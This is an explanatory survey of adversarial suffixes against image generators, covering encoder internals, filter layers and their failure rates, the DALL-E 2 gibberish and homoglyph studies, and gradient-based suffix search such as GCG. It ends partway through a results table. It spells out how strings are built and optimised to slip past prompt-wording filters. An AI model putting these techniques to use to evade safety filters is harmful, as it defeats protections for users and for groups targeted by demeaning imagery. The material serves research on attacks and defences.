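# Adversarial suffixes and the safety filters of image generation models

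## How an image generator reads a prompt, and where safety is applied

An adversarial suffix is a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end of a prompt that makes an image generator draw something the prompt's plain wording does not ask for. A search program picks the tokens, and the result often looks like nonsense to a person. A common harmless test is the entity swap, in which the prompt asks for one thing, such as a horse, and the suffix has to make the model draw another, such as a swan. Suffixes matter for safety because companies put filters around their image generators, and a filter that examines only the wording gets little information from meaningless words.

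How a program finds a suffix depends on its access to the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work up to June 2024, divides attacks into white-box and black-box. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, while in a black-box attack the attacker has only its outputs. White-box access lets a program compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. Most of the attacks and defences in the survey concern Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone can download, and so they also concern CLIP, the network that early versions of Stable Diffusion use to encode text.

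### From words to a picture

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens. For "a red cube", an example from *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the tokens are "a", "red", "cu" and "be". The text encoder, a neural network trained separately from the image model, then turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The encoder's self-attention layers mix information between tokens, so the embedding for "be" also contains some information about "cu" and "red". *DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) concludes that an unwanted meaning can be spread across the whole sequence of embeddings, even when no single word expresses it.

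According to *oboro* (2025), CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs to place the embeddings of matching images and texts close together in one shared space, so "a photo of a dog" lands near photographs of dogs. A program can therefore measure, without generating an image, how far a string moves a prompt towards some other picture.

The image model works on a latent, a compressed version of a picture. According to Zhang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's developers add random noise to the latents of real images during training, and a denoising network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise and the sampler removes some of it. This repeats, often for dozens of steps. At each step, cross-attention layers use the prompt's embeddings to update every region of the latent, which is how "red" and "cube" shape particular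 parts of the image. Finally, a decoder turns the clean latent into pixels.

Left to itself, the network follows the prompt only loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the link. At every step the network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅, t) + α · [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, ∅, t)]

Here z is the current latent, t the step, c the prompt's embeddings and ∅ the absence of a prompt. The guidance scale α is greater than one. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) set α to 7.5 for four of their five generators, which multiplies the prompt's contribution by that amount. If a suffix alters c, guidance also magnifies the effect of that change. The generator already computes responses with and without the prompt, and Li and colleagues built a detector that uses the difference between the internal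 activations behind them.

Many newer generators replace noise prediction with flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity that carries the latent from noise to image. Newer generators also differ in where the text enters the network. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models with cross-attention layers from models that join text and image tokens in one sequence and apply attention across both. The joint designs either share parameters between text and image (single-stream) or use separate parameters for each (dual-stream).

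### Text encoders after CLIP

The larger change is in the encoder itself. CLIP handles concepts and style well but has trouble with complex syntax and spelling, so Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 added T5, a language model from Google. Developers have since moved to general-purpose language models and to vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives reasons for choosing Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model: its language and visual spaces already match, it has kept most of its language ability, and it accepts images as input, which image editing needs. The *Z-Image* (2025) report cites its encoder's command of both English and Chinese. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a newer vision-language model, with frozen weights, as the encoder. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested *InGuard*, a safety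 system from Alibaba, on five open generators, none of which uses CLIP.

| Generator | Text encoder | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | *oboro* |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL | Spingarn and colleagues |
| FLUX.1 | T5-XXL, plus one summary vector from CLIP | Spingarn and colleagues |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ByT5 | *InGuard* |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | *Qwen-Image Technical Report* |
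| Z-Image | Qwen3-4B | *Z-Image* |
| FLUX.2 klein | Qwen3 | Spingarn and colleagues |
| InternVL-U | InternVL3.5 | *InGuard* |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen3-VL | *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |
| i1 | T5Gemma-2B | Zeng and colleagues |

Results on CLIP may therefore not carry over to current models, though it is uncertain how much difference a richer encoder makes. Spingarn and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with an average of its embeddings in unrelated sentences, which removes the information the token had taken from the rest of the prompt. When they preserved only the identity of whole words and their positions, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 still produced images that a vision-language model rated about as highly as the originals. This suggests that the image model does much of the combining of words itself and often makes little use of the context that a large encoder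 supplies.

Wang and colleagues offer some direct evidence on transfer. They took two older collections of adversarial prompts, both tuned against early versions of Stable Diffusion, and ran them on their five generators. An automatic judge found sexual content in 45 to 60 percent of the images from one collection and in 1 to 26 percent of those from the other. But the rate was 31 to 77 percent for the team's own prompts, which were in ordinary language and had no tuning. It is therefore unclear from these figures how much of the older prompts' success came from their adversarial wording.

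### Safety measures along the path

The simplest measure is a list of banned words, checked before the encoder runs. In 2023 Midjourney refused prompts that contained "placenta" or "fallopian tubes" but accepted "liver" and "kidney", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks porn by banning words* (2023). The company's founder, David Holz, called the bans a stopgap. Because a word list only compares strings, it blocks requests for harmless anatomical diagrams and misses any string that nobody thought to ban.

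A text classifier reads the whole prompt and can use context. It usually runs on its own small language model, because a large one would slow the service down. Since this model is separate from the generator, it may represent a nonsense string differently. Wang and colleagues compared two such classifiers with small ones that work on the embeddings from each generator's own encoder. The separate classifiers wrongly flagged 8.0 and 13.1 percent of harmless prompts, and the embedding checks wrongly flagged between 3.8 and 6.6 percent. An embedding check uses the same vectors that guide the image, though Wang and colleagues average them into one before classifying, and it runs before any image is generated.

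Concept erasure changes the generator's weights so that it no longer draws a given subject. It doesn't inspect prompts or images while the service runs, so it cannot report attempts to generate that subject. It can also unintentionally make the generator worse at drawing related subjects. Developers can intervene earlier by filtering the training data. The first stage of Qwen-Image-2.0's training included a filter against sexual and other unsuitable material.

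Steering leaves the weights alone and alters the embeddings or the intermediate states of a single request. Tan and colleagues compute a direction w in embedding space for each category of unsafe content and subtract the part of the prompt's embeddings X that points along it:

X′ = X − λ Σ (Xw)wᵀ

The sum runs over the categories, and λ sets the strength. The method also dampens unsafe features inside the denoising network, because correcting the text can fail to remove the unsafe meaning of an indirectly worded request. Steering produces an image where a filter would refuse the request, but someone must work out the directions in advance. The version in *InGuard* uses 34 concepts and made 30 to 68 percent of unsafe images safe, depending on the generator.

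Other measures examine the image while it forms. In a flow-matching model, multiplying the predicted velocity by the remaining time and adding the result to the current latent gives a rough preview of the finished latent. On one fast generator with nine steps, Wang and colleagues could recognise the scene in these previews by the third or fourth step. Their detector acts roughly halfway through generation, and its accuracy is within two percentage points of a check on the finished image. It can catch content that no prompt check was designed to catch, but it works from an estimate of the finished image.

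An image classifier checks only the finished picture, so a nonsense suffix in the prompt won't stop it from flagging content it has learned to recognize. It can flag only the categories it has labels for. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker flags sexual content, so detecting gore requires another classifier or further training. The check also runs only after the service has spent the compute to generate the whole image.

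Commercial services combine several of these. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes refusals before a request reaches the image system, then a monitor that examines all text and images going in and the picture coming out. The monitor is a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about the intent of a prompt and about its content policies. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index already lists a card for the next version, Images 2.6.)

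Wang and colleagues used 10,000 test prompts, some of them harmless. With no protection, between 44 and 57 percent of requests ended safely. A text classifier and an image classifier together raised this to between 97.0 and 98.8 percent, and *InGuard* raised it to between 97.9 and 98.8 percent. The two systems differed more on harmless requests. The separate classifiers blocked or visibly changed about 10 percent of them, compared with 3 to 5 percent for *InGuard*. The comparison did not match the two systems' thresholds. The test prompts describe real images in ordinary language, and Wang and colleagues leave adversarial rewriting to future work.

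### Counting successes and false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their target, and it means little without a definition of success. In the entity swap, one experimenter may count any picture that contains a swan, while another may count only pictures in which the horse is gone. Defence papers often report a defence success rate instead. Tan and colleagues count the unsafe images a model produces with and without a defence and report the percentage reduction, so a drop from 200 unsafe images to 20 would be a defence success rate of 90 percent. A vision-language model decides which images are unsafe, so its errors affect the result.

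A system that refused every request would score perfectly on such a measure, so researchers also report the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a detector wrongly flags. Li and colleagues compare detectors at a fixed rate of 5 percent, or at most 15 mistakes on their 300 harmless test prompts. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

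### Cultural-respect constraints

A cultural-respect constraint is a rule, filter label or training aim meant to stop images that demean a culture or violate what it holds sacred. The phrase is not an established technical term.

An older version of Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* prohibits images and prompts that are "inherently disrespectful, aggressive, or otherwise abusive", but it doesn't name any culture or explain how to judge disrespect. An older, undated policy for Microsoft's Image Creator, on Bing, more specifically prohibits content that denigrates or degrades people because of ethnicity, national origin, religious affiliation or caste, among other traits. This clause protects individuals and groups, so whether it covers mocking a sacred object would depend on whether a moderator sees the picture as an attack on the believers.

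To enforce such a rule automatically, a developer needs a filter label, a category that a classifier can assign. *InGuard* has labels for pornography, gore and five copyrighted cartoon characters, but none for culture, and it lists hate as a category still to explore. The cartoon label is already difficult, because the classifier has to flag Doraemon, a blue robot cat, but pass "a round blue robot animal without ears". A classifier for a sacred figure would likewise have to distinguish the figure from a lookalike. It would also have to judge whether the treatment is disrespectful, and viewers from different communities may disagree about that.

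Making the constraint a training aim would build it into the generator through the choice of data, concept erasure or the scores that reward some outputs over others. The Qwen Team tuned Qwen-Image-2.0 with reward models for aesthetics, agreement between text and image, portrait quality, instruction following and visual consistency, none of which concerns cultural respect.

Written policy therefore prohibits more than the software blocks. Midjourney states in a newer version of its guidelines that an input the system does not block is not necessarily allowed, and that the rules also apply to images users make in private. A user whose suffix produces a demeaning picture has broken such a rule even if no filter blocked the request, but enforcement then depends on a person seeing the image and reporting it.

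## 2022: made-up words and single characters that change the image

A text encoder turns any string into embeddings, so an image generator draws a picture even for nonsense. In 2022 researchers reported that some nonsense strings repeatedly produced the same kind of picture. They worked by hand, copying gibberish out of images or assembling words from pieces. Automatic search for such strings came a year later.

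### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

When a prompt asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a picture with writing in it, the writing often came out as gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, used some of this gibberish as new prompts, with access only to the model's API. In their main example, they asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and transcribed the words in the resulting image. When used as prompts, "Vicootes" gave pictures of vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave birds. A second try with the farmers produced a longer string that gave insects. When they joined the bird and insect strings with the word "eating", some of the images showed birds eating bugs. They concluded that DALL-E 2 seemed to have its own vocabulary, and warned that such strings might get past filters that check a prompt's wording.

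Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that the insect string produced insects in only about half of its images, and mostly other animals in the rest. The bird string was more consistent, though it produced flying insects in some artistic styles. Some of the gibberish led to random images, and finding a robust string took a lot of trial and error. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, noted that Daras and Dimakis had not specified how many attempts the bird result took. The number matters because anyone who tries many strings and reports the good ones will find a few by luck.

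Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, argued on Twitter that luck explained most of Daras and Dimakis's results. According to VICE's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*, adding "3D render" to the insect string gave sea creatures and rocks. In another example, Daras and Dimakis had asked for two whales talking about food and got a string that produced images of seafood. When Hilton tried to repeat this, according to IFLScience's *Text to image AI has created its own secret language*, he got "Evve waeles", which he took for nonsense or a garbled "whales". But he agreed that the bird string returned birds every time, and suggested that it might look like the Latin name of a species.

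In *Reading tea leaves*, on AI Weirdness, the writer Janelle Shane described informal tests in which she used text from DALL-E 2's pictures as prompts. Text from a picture of tea leaves produced pictures of tea, but a label from a chart of mammals produced food and grand architecture. She also tried "wltlttf", a string with no connection to DALL-E 2, and it gave equally recognisable pictures, so a clear picture is no evidence that a string has a stable meaning. Shane still guessed that the gibberish was not random, partly because it often shared letters with words in the original prompt.

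Her point shows why a control group is needed. Fraser (2026) used several in a single-author preprint, *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Fraser generated 16 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each of 354 strings. Each string's score was the share of its images whose closest match, among all 5,664 images, came from the same string.

| Type of string | Number | Mean score |
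|---|---|---|
| Known words, such as "mushroom" | 4 | 0.672 |
| Invented words made from English sound clusters, such as "cr-" and "-oid" | 200 | 0.371 |
| Random pronounceable strings | 100 | 0.209 |
| Strings of consonants | 50 | 0.141 |

If the images had nothing to do with the string, the score would be about 0.003, so even random letters affect the picture to some extent. But at least half of the random pronounceable strings scored no higher than 0.0625, which is one image in 16. Most of them produced a mix of pictures.

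Fraser credits the invented words' higher score to sound symbolism, the tendency for certain sounds to go with certain meanings. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of recognisable pieces of words. Three invented words with perfect scores passed Fraser's check for existing meanings, but two of them, "crashax" and "broomix", contain "crash" and "broom". Fraser had excluded "crashor" because it contains "crash".

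Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) ran a more controlled test in *Kiki or Bouba?*. People tend to match "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a round one, so the two researchers built 648 words, such as "kitaki" and "bodubo", from letters with one association or the other. They placed the images generated from these words on a scale in CLIP's embedding space, from adjectives like "round" to adjectives like "spiky". With Stable Diffusion, a randomly chosen spiky word scored as spikier than a randomly chosen round word about 74 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. People asked to match pairs of these words to their images were right only 55 percent of the time. *What does Kiki look like?* (2024) partly contradicts the finding, since the effect in CLIP varied with the test used. The sound of a word probably has a weak influence on the picture.

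### Words from pieces of several languages

Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offered a more ordinary explanation for the bird string. CLIP's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into frequent pieces. "Apoploe" shares its first pieces with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. The string may therefore have produced birds at least partly because some of its tokens were already associated with them. On this account, DALL-E 2 had no secret language, and the phrase "hidden vocabulary" may mislead. The narrower claim that a few strings reliably produce one subject survived the criticism, and the spelling of those strings often suggests why they do.

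Millière then built such words deliberately. He combined parts of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for "birds" (*Vögel*, *uccelli*, *oiseaux* and *pájaros*) into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds. Developers collect image-caption pairs from the web in many languages, so a model can learn to associate pieces of foreign words with pictures even if nobody planned it. Unlike the gibberish that Daras and Dimakis collected, these words let a person choose the subject in advance, and someone who knows the languages could work out what they mean.

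The made-up words did not always work in another model. "Farpapmaripterling", a mixture of four words for "butterfly", produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, which has a different architecture, tokenizer and training data. A different mixture of the same words, "maripofarterling", produced butterflies in both. Millière included sample images but did not report success rates, so his examples show that the method can work but not how often.

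He also found that a made-up word could work without containing any meaningful piece of a real word, as long as it resembled the names in some category. Fake Latin species names produced plants and animals, and invented place names produced scenery from the country whose place names they resembled. "Woldenbüchel" produced what looked like a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" an old Italian town. For "Beaussoncour", DALL-E 2 drew a historic French town, while DALL-E mini drew something like 17th-century French portraits.

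Millière expected lists of banned words to miss invented words. He considered a stricter rule that would reject every word outside a large multilingual vocabulary, but this would also reject many proper names and typos. He suggested checking the finished image as well.

### One character from another script

The invented place names showed that spelling alone can bring a culture into a picture. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, found that one character can be enough. They mainly used homoglyphs, characters that look like others but belong to different scripts. The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A look identical, but Unicode, the standard for storing text, gives each its own number, so software receives three different inputs.

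The team first changed letters in words that hardly matter to the content. They replaced the "A" in "A city in bright sunshine" with a Greek "A", and DALL-E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens. In "A photo of an actress", they replaced the "o" of "of" with a Korean, Arabic or Indian character. Nearly all the images showed stereotypes of the corresponding culture in clothing, jewellery and sometimes art style. For "A photo of a flag", DALL-E 2 tended to draw American flags. A Greek "A" changed them to Greek flags, but a Cyrillic "A" had a less specific effect, producing flags from a wide range of European countries.

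A homoglyph in an important word could also keep the object it named out of the image. When "Big Ben in the rain" was written with a Cyrillic "B", DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without Big Ben.

To measure the cultural effect, Struppek and colleagues wrote three sets of ten simple prompts, each with a gap for the extra character:

- The people set asks for faces, couples, families and groups, as in "The face of a # man".
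- The buildings set asks for towns, landmarks and monuments, as in "A small # town".
- The miscellaneous set covers food, clothing, religion, festivals and other customs, as in "Traditional # food".

They generated images with the gap closed up and with a homoglyph in it. The character therefore stood alone, like an adjective, and a reader could spot it more easily than a replaced letter. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 they made ten images per prompt in each condition, using the same random seeds, so that each pair of images started from the same noise. A separate CLIP model then compared both images with a version of the prompt that named the expected culture, such as "A small Greek town". The measure, Relative Bias, is the average percentage increase in similarity:

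Relative Bias = (1/N) Σ [S(x̃ᵢ, zᵢ) − S(xᵢ, zᵢ)] / S(xᵢ, zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the plain image, x̃ᵢ the image with the homoglyph, zᵢ the prompt that names the culture, and N the number of pairs. S is cosine similarity, which is higher when two embeddings point in more similar directions. In an invented example with two pairs, the similarity to "A small Greek town" rises from 0.20 to 0.26, an increase of 30 percent, and the similarity to "The face of a Greek man" rises from 0.25 to 0.275, an increase of 10 percent. The Relative Bias is then 20 percent.

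The score measures how strongly CLIP associates the images with a culture's name. It can't distinguish a respectful picture from a demeaning one, and it depends on what that CLIP model has learned about the culture.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the Greek character mainly affected buildings. The Korean and African characters strongly changed the appearance of people and had a clear effect on the other sets. The Arabic character affected all three sets, and the Cyrillic one had a weaker but noticeable effect. The "African" character is an "o" with a dot below, which is also a letter in Vietnamese. It led to African imagery in Stable Diffusion but Vietnamese imagery in DALL-E 2.

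DALL-E 2 showed a similar pattern with more variation, partly because its users could not fix the random seed. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 the effects were smaller and almost disappeared for the Cyrillic and African characters, but the Korean effect seemed stronger. Long prompts or explicit details such as blond hair could weaken or hide the effect in any of these models.

### Evidence that the text encoder is the cause

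DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 both use CLIP's text encoder. Struppek and colleagues plotted its embeddings of single characters and found that characters from the same script clustered together. They then subtracted the embedding of a Latin "o" from that of a non-Latin character and added the difference to the embedding of the prompt "A man sitting at a table". The images took on features of the culture associated with the character, although the prompt's text had not changed. This is strong evidence that the embeddings already contain the cultural signal when they reach the image model.

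A statistical test measured the association directly. For Greek, the team took ten Latin letters, ten Greek letters, seven words such as "American" and "Berlin", and seven words such as "Athens" and "Crete". For each word w they computed

s(w) = average similarity of w to the Latin letters − average similarity of w to the Greek letters

The effect size d is the average s of the Western words minus the average s of the Greek words, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the words. A value near zero means no association between script and culture. The team repeated the test for four other scripts and on a multilingual version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages.

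| Script | Effect size in CLIP | Effect size in multilingual CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | −0.46 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| Korean | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.40 |

All five results for CLIP are statistically significant, and none for the multilingual encoder are. Cyrillic has the largest effect size in CLIP but the weakest overall effect on the images, so a strong association in the encoder does not guarantee a strong effect on the image.

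The multilingual result suggests that an encoder trained on more text in other scripts associates a single foreign character less strongly with a culture. Many current generators use multilingual encoders. But this test compared embeddings and involved no images, and it used so few characters and words that it could have missed a weak association.

### Homoglyph unlearning

Since the encoder was the source of the problem, Struppek and colleagues repaired the encoder and left the image model alone. They started with two identical copies. One copy, E, stayed fixed as a teacher, and training adjusted the other, E′, to minimise this loss:

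L = −avg S(E(z), E′(z)) − Σₕ avg S(E(z), E′(z ⊕ h))

The first term trains E′ to give ordinary prompts z the same embeddings as before. In the second term, z ⊕ h is the prompt z with a homoglyph h in place of one Latin letter. This term trains E′ to give z ⊕ h the embedding that the teacher gives z. The sum runs over the homoglyphs that the encoder should learn to ignore.

Training took 500 steps and covered five homoglyphs. Each step used 128 ordinary prompts and 128 more for each homoglyph. The training removed almost all of the measured bias, though small effects remained in a few cases, such as the African character. Image quality hardly changed. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones (lower is better), rose from 17.05 to 17.22. Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, developers can use the repaired encoder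 in other systems built on the same version of CLIP without retraining those systems.

The main limitation is coverage, since the published results concern the five characters used in training and the method deals with look-alikes rather than non-Latin characters in general. A service could instead detect unexpected scripts and then block the prompt, warn the user or convert the characters to Latin ones. That is simpler, but blocking all non-Latin text would stop people from writing names and places in their own script.

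Some users may want the effect. Struppek and colleagues point out that these models favour Western imagery by default, and that a character from a user's own script can shift the pictures towards the user's culture. But they also warn that a malicious prompt-writing tool, for example, could insert homoglyphs so that ordinary requests produce racist stereotypes, and the user would see nothing wrong with the text.

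Struppek and colleagues chose homoglyphs by script, rather than optimising them towards a target image as in later adversarial suffix attacks. They measured stereotypes and did not test whether a homoglyph gets a prompt past a safety filter. There may be no reason for a filter to block "A photo of an actress" in any script, but the image can still demean the culture it depicts.

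## 2023: automatic search for suffixes

In 2023 researchers began to use programs to find strings that change an image. Such a program needs a score for how well a suffix works and a way to choose which suffixes to score, because there are far too many to try all of them.

### Why the search is hard

CLIP's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 50,000ᵏ possible suffixes of k tokens. For five tokens, that is about 3 × 10²³ suffixes, which would take about ten billion years to check at a million a second. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (Shahgir, Kong and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure nearer 10²⁴ for the number of suffixes.

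Programs that train neural networks handle large searches with gradient descent, repeatedly using the gradient to adjust every number slightly. Tokens can't be adjusted slightly. A program can move an embedding a little way from "horse" towards "swan", but the new vector usually matches no token, so nobody could type it. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier research also found that such in-between vectors mean little to a generator.

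Computing the gradient takes a lot of computation if the score depends on the finished picture. The calculation has to run backwards through the denoising steps and then through the table that converts tokens to vectors, which has no gradient of its own, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*. Generating an image for every candidate is also slow. Williams and colleagues estimate that one common search method would need at least 512 images per step.

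Most searches therefore use only the text encoder, which is fast and provides all the information the image model receives about the prompt. Because the program never checks a generated image, a suffix with a good score may still fail.

### From HotFlip to the greedy coordinate gradient

Most of these programs use a method that began with text classifiers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) looked for single-character changes that would make a classifier mislabel a news story. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a story about Soweto from the World category to Science and Technology.

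HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character in the text is 1 and all the others are 0. A program can compute a gradient for each entry, including the zeros, as if the entries could vary smoothly. If gᵢ(b) is the gradient of the classifier's error for character b at position i, then replacing a with b changes the error by approximately

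gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

One forward pass and one backward pass through the classifier give this estimate for every possible swap. An exact answer would take a separate forward pass for each swap, or about 250,000 passes to find the best single replacement in a five-token CLIP suffix.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, applied the idea to whole tokens and added a second check. They wanted to find out what language models had already learned, without training them further. At each step their program picked one slot, used the gradient to list the most promising tokens for it, and then ran the model on each to find the best. For judging whether a film review was positive, the best trigger words for the model RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With these nonsensical words, RoBERTa classified 91 percent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85 percent for a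 prompt the team had written by hand.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the greedy coordinate gradient method, or GCG, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a paper on the safety training of language models. GCG is a small extension of AutoPrompt. The main change is that it considers swaps in every slot at each step instead of in one slot chosen in advance.

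Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used GCG for a harmless purpose. They took an ordinary prompt, collected 100 responses to it from a language model, and searched for a different prompt that would make the same responses likely. For example, the search turned "Name two ways to aerate soil" into "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". Searches that started from arbitrary tokens produced prompts about as good as GPT-4's guesses at the original. The search did better when it started from GPT-4's guess, improving on that guess for 92 percent of the prompts.

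In February 2023, a few months before GCG, *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues) described PEZ, which uses gradient search to find prompts that reproduce a given picture or style in Stable Diffusion. PEZ keeps a set of continuous vectors. At each step it rounds them to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the unrounded vectors. The search maximizes the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the target picture.

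### The entity-swap objective

Shahgir and colleagues wanted to know why some attacks succeed and others fail, so they needed a harmless task with a definite target. They wrote 100 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, such as "A backpack in a forest" and "A cabin in a forest". The generator had to be able to draw both sentences, and the pictures had to look different. They also produced 1,000 pairs automatically from the captions in MS-COCO, a large collection of photographs.

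Let o be the original sentence, g the goal sentence, and x the original sentence with a suffix. The function H joins the embeddings of all the tokens in a text into one long vector. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, and the team padded every text to that length so that the vectors could be compared. The score is

S(x) = w₁ cos(H(x), H(g)) − w₂ cos(H(x), H(o))

where cos is cosine similarity. The first term rewards a suffix for bringing the prompt closer to the goal, and the second penalises it for leaving the prompt close to the original. Shahgir and colleagues gave both terms a weight of 1.

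With no suffix, x is the same as o, so the score is cos(H(o), H(g)) − 1, which can't be above zero. A positive score means that the prompt's embedding is closer to that of the goal sentence than to that of the original. If w₁ is zero, the search only moves the prompt away from the original, which can remove an object without putting any particular object in its place.

### The search loop

For the entity swap, the basic GCG loop works as follows:

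1. The program computes the gradient for every slot in the suffix and makes a shortlist of the tokens that should raise the score most.
2. It creates a batch of new prompts, each with one randomly chosen slot changed to a token from that slot's shortlist.
3. It runs every new prompt through the encoder and computes its actual score.
4. It keeps the prompt with the highest score and starts again from there.

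For each suffix, Shahgir and colleagues ran 100 rounds and scored 512 candidate prompts in each, for a total of 51,200. This is a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes, so the program may miss the best one. The whole project, including image generation and automatic judging, took about 500 hours on one graphics card.

They also tried a version that replaces several tokens at once, starting with the whole suffix and gradually reducing the share to a quarter. CLIP tends to treat a prompt as a collection of words whose order matters little, so a new token may not have to fit its neighbours. This version succeeded in 26.4 percent of 1,000 attempts, compared with 24.4 percent for the single-swap version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

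### A worked example

The arithmetic is easier to follow with an invented encoder that represents each token as a pair of numbers. The first number measures how much the token suggests "horse" and the second how much it suggests "swan". The encoder averages the pairs in four token slots, and the score is the second number of the average minus the first.

The prompt contains "horse", with the vector (1, 0), and "lake", with the vector (0.5, 0.5). The two suffix slots start at (0, 0). The program then follows the gradient to a token with the vector (0.1, 0.9).

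| Suffix | Average of the four slots | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 0) | (0.375, 0.125) | −0.25 |
| (0.1, 0.9) and (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.35) | −0.05 |
| (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.425, 0.575) | +0.15 |

Shahgir and colleagues added a suffix to a prompt for a horse in a lake, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated a swan instead in nine of ten attempts. The prompt still contained the word "horse", but the suffix had a stronger effect on the image.

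In this toy encoder, the program could skip step 3 because the gradient predicts each token's effect exactly. Each token adds a quarter of the difference between its two numbers (second minus first), whatever the other slots contain. The token (0.1, 0.9) adds 0.2, and a token (0.8, 0.2) would subtract 0.15.

A real encoder is less predictable because its attention layers mix information between tokens. The effect of a token depends on the rest of the prompt, and two tokens that each raise the score may work badly together. The gradient also describes only very small changes, while replacing a token is a large one. A shortlisted swap can therefore lower the score, so the program has to check.

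Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how rough the estimate is. They searched for text that strongly activates particular features inside Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. Among the swaps that GCG sampled, those the gradient ranked higher were hardly more likely to help, but the highest-ranked ones accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The gradient is useful mainly because it occasionally finds a very good swap, which the program can recognise only by scoring it. The estimate may be more or less rough in CLIP, which they did not test.

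Luck also affects the result. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated GCG from the same starting text, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that no suffix exists. Shahgir and colleagues ran their search ten times for each pair of sentences.

### The five-character study

In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) tested whether adding five characters to the end of a prompt could change the picture. Their programs searched for these characters using CLIP's text encoder, without running the image model. An earlier attack that learned from the image model's outputs had needed 10,000 queries for each prompt.

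In the first task, the program only had to change the meaning. If τ is the encoder, x the original prompt and x′ the prompt with the extra characters, it looked for the x′ that minimises

cos(τ(x), τ(x′))

The team compared three ways of searching for a suffix. A greedy search selected the five characters that lowered the similarity most. A gradient method treated the choice of characters as a continuous problem. A genetic algorithm randomly changed a population of 20 candidate strings over 50 generations, using the similarity to decide which were best. It tested about 1,000 candidates for each prompt.

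In the second task, the program had to remove one object and leave the rest of the scene. To erase the man from "A snake and a young man", the team first asked ChatGPT for ten sentences that ended with "and a young man". They removed those words from each sentence and recorded how every number in the embedding changed. They then kept only the dimensions that had moved in a consistent direction:

Iⱼ = 1 if |Σᵢ sign(dᵢⱼ)| > εn, and 0 otherwise

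Here dᵢⱼ is the change in dimension j for sentence i, and n is the number of sentences. With ten sentences and ε set to 0.9, all ten had to agree, although Zhuang and colleagues call this a majority vote. The search then minimised the similarity only in the selected dimensions.

They tested both tasks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 everyday prompts and ten images per prompt. They scored the images with CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text. The text was the original prompt in the first task and the object to be erased in the second, so a lower score means a more effective suffix.

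| Five characters from | Score after changing the scene | Score after erasing an object |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.277 | 0.229 |
| Random choice | 0.271 | 0.223 |
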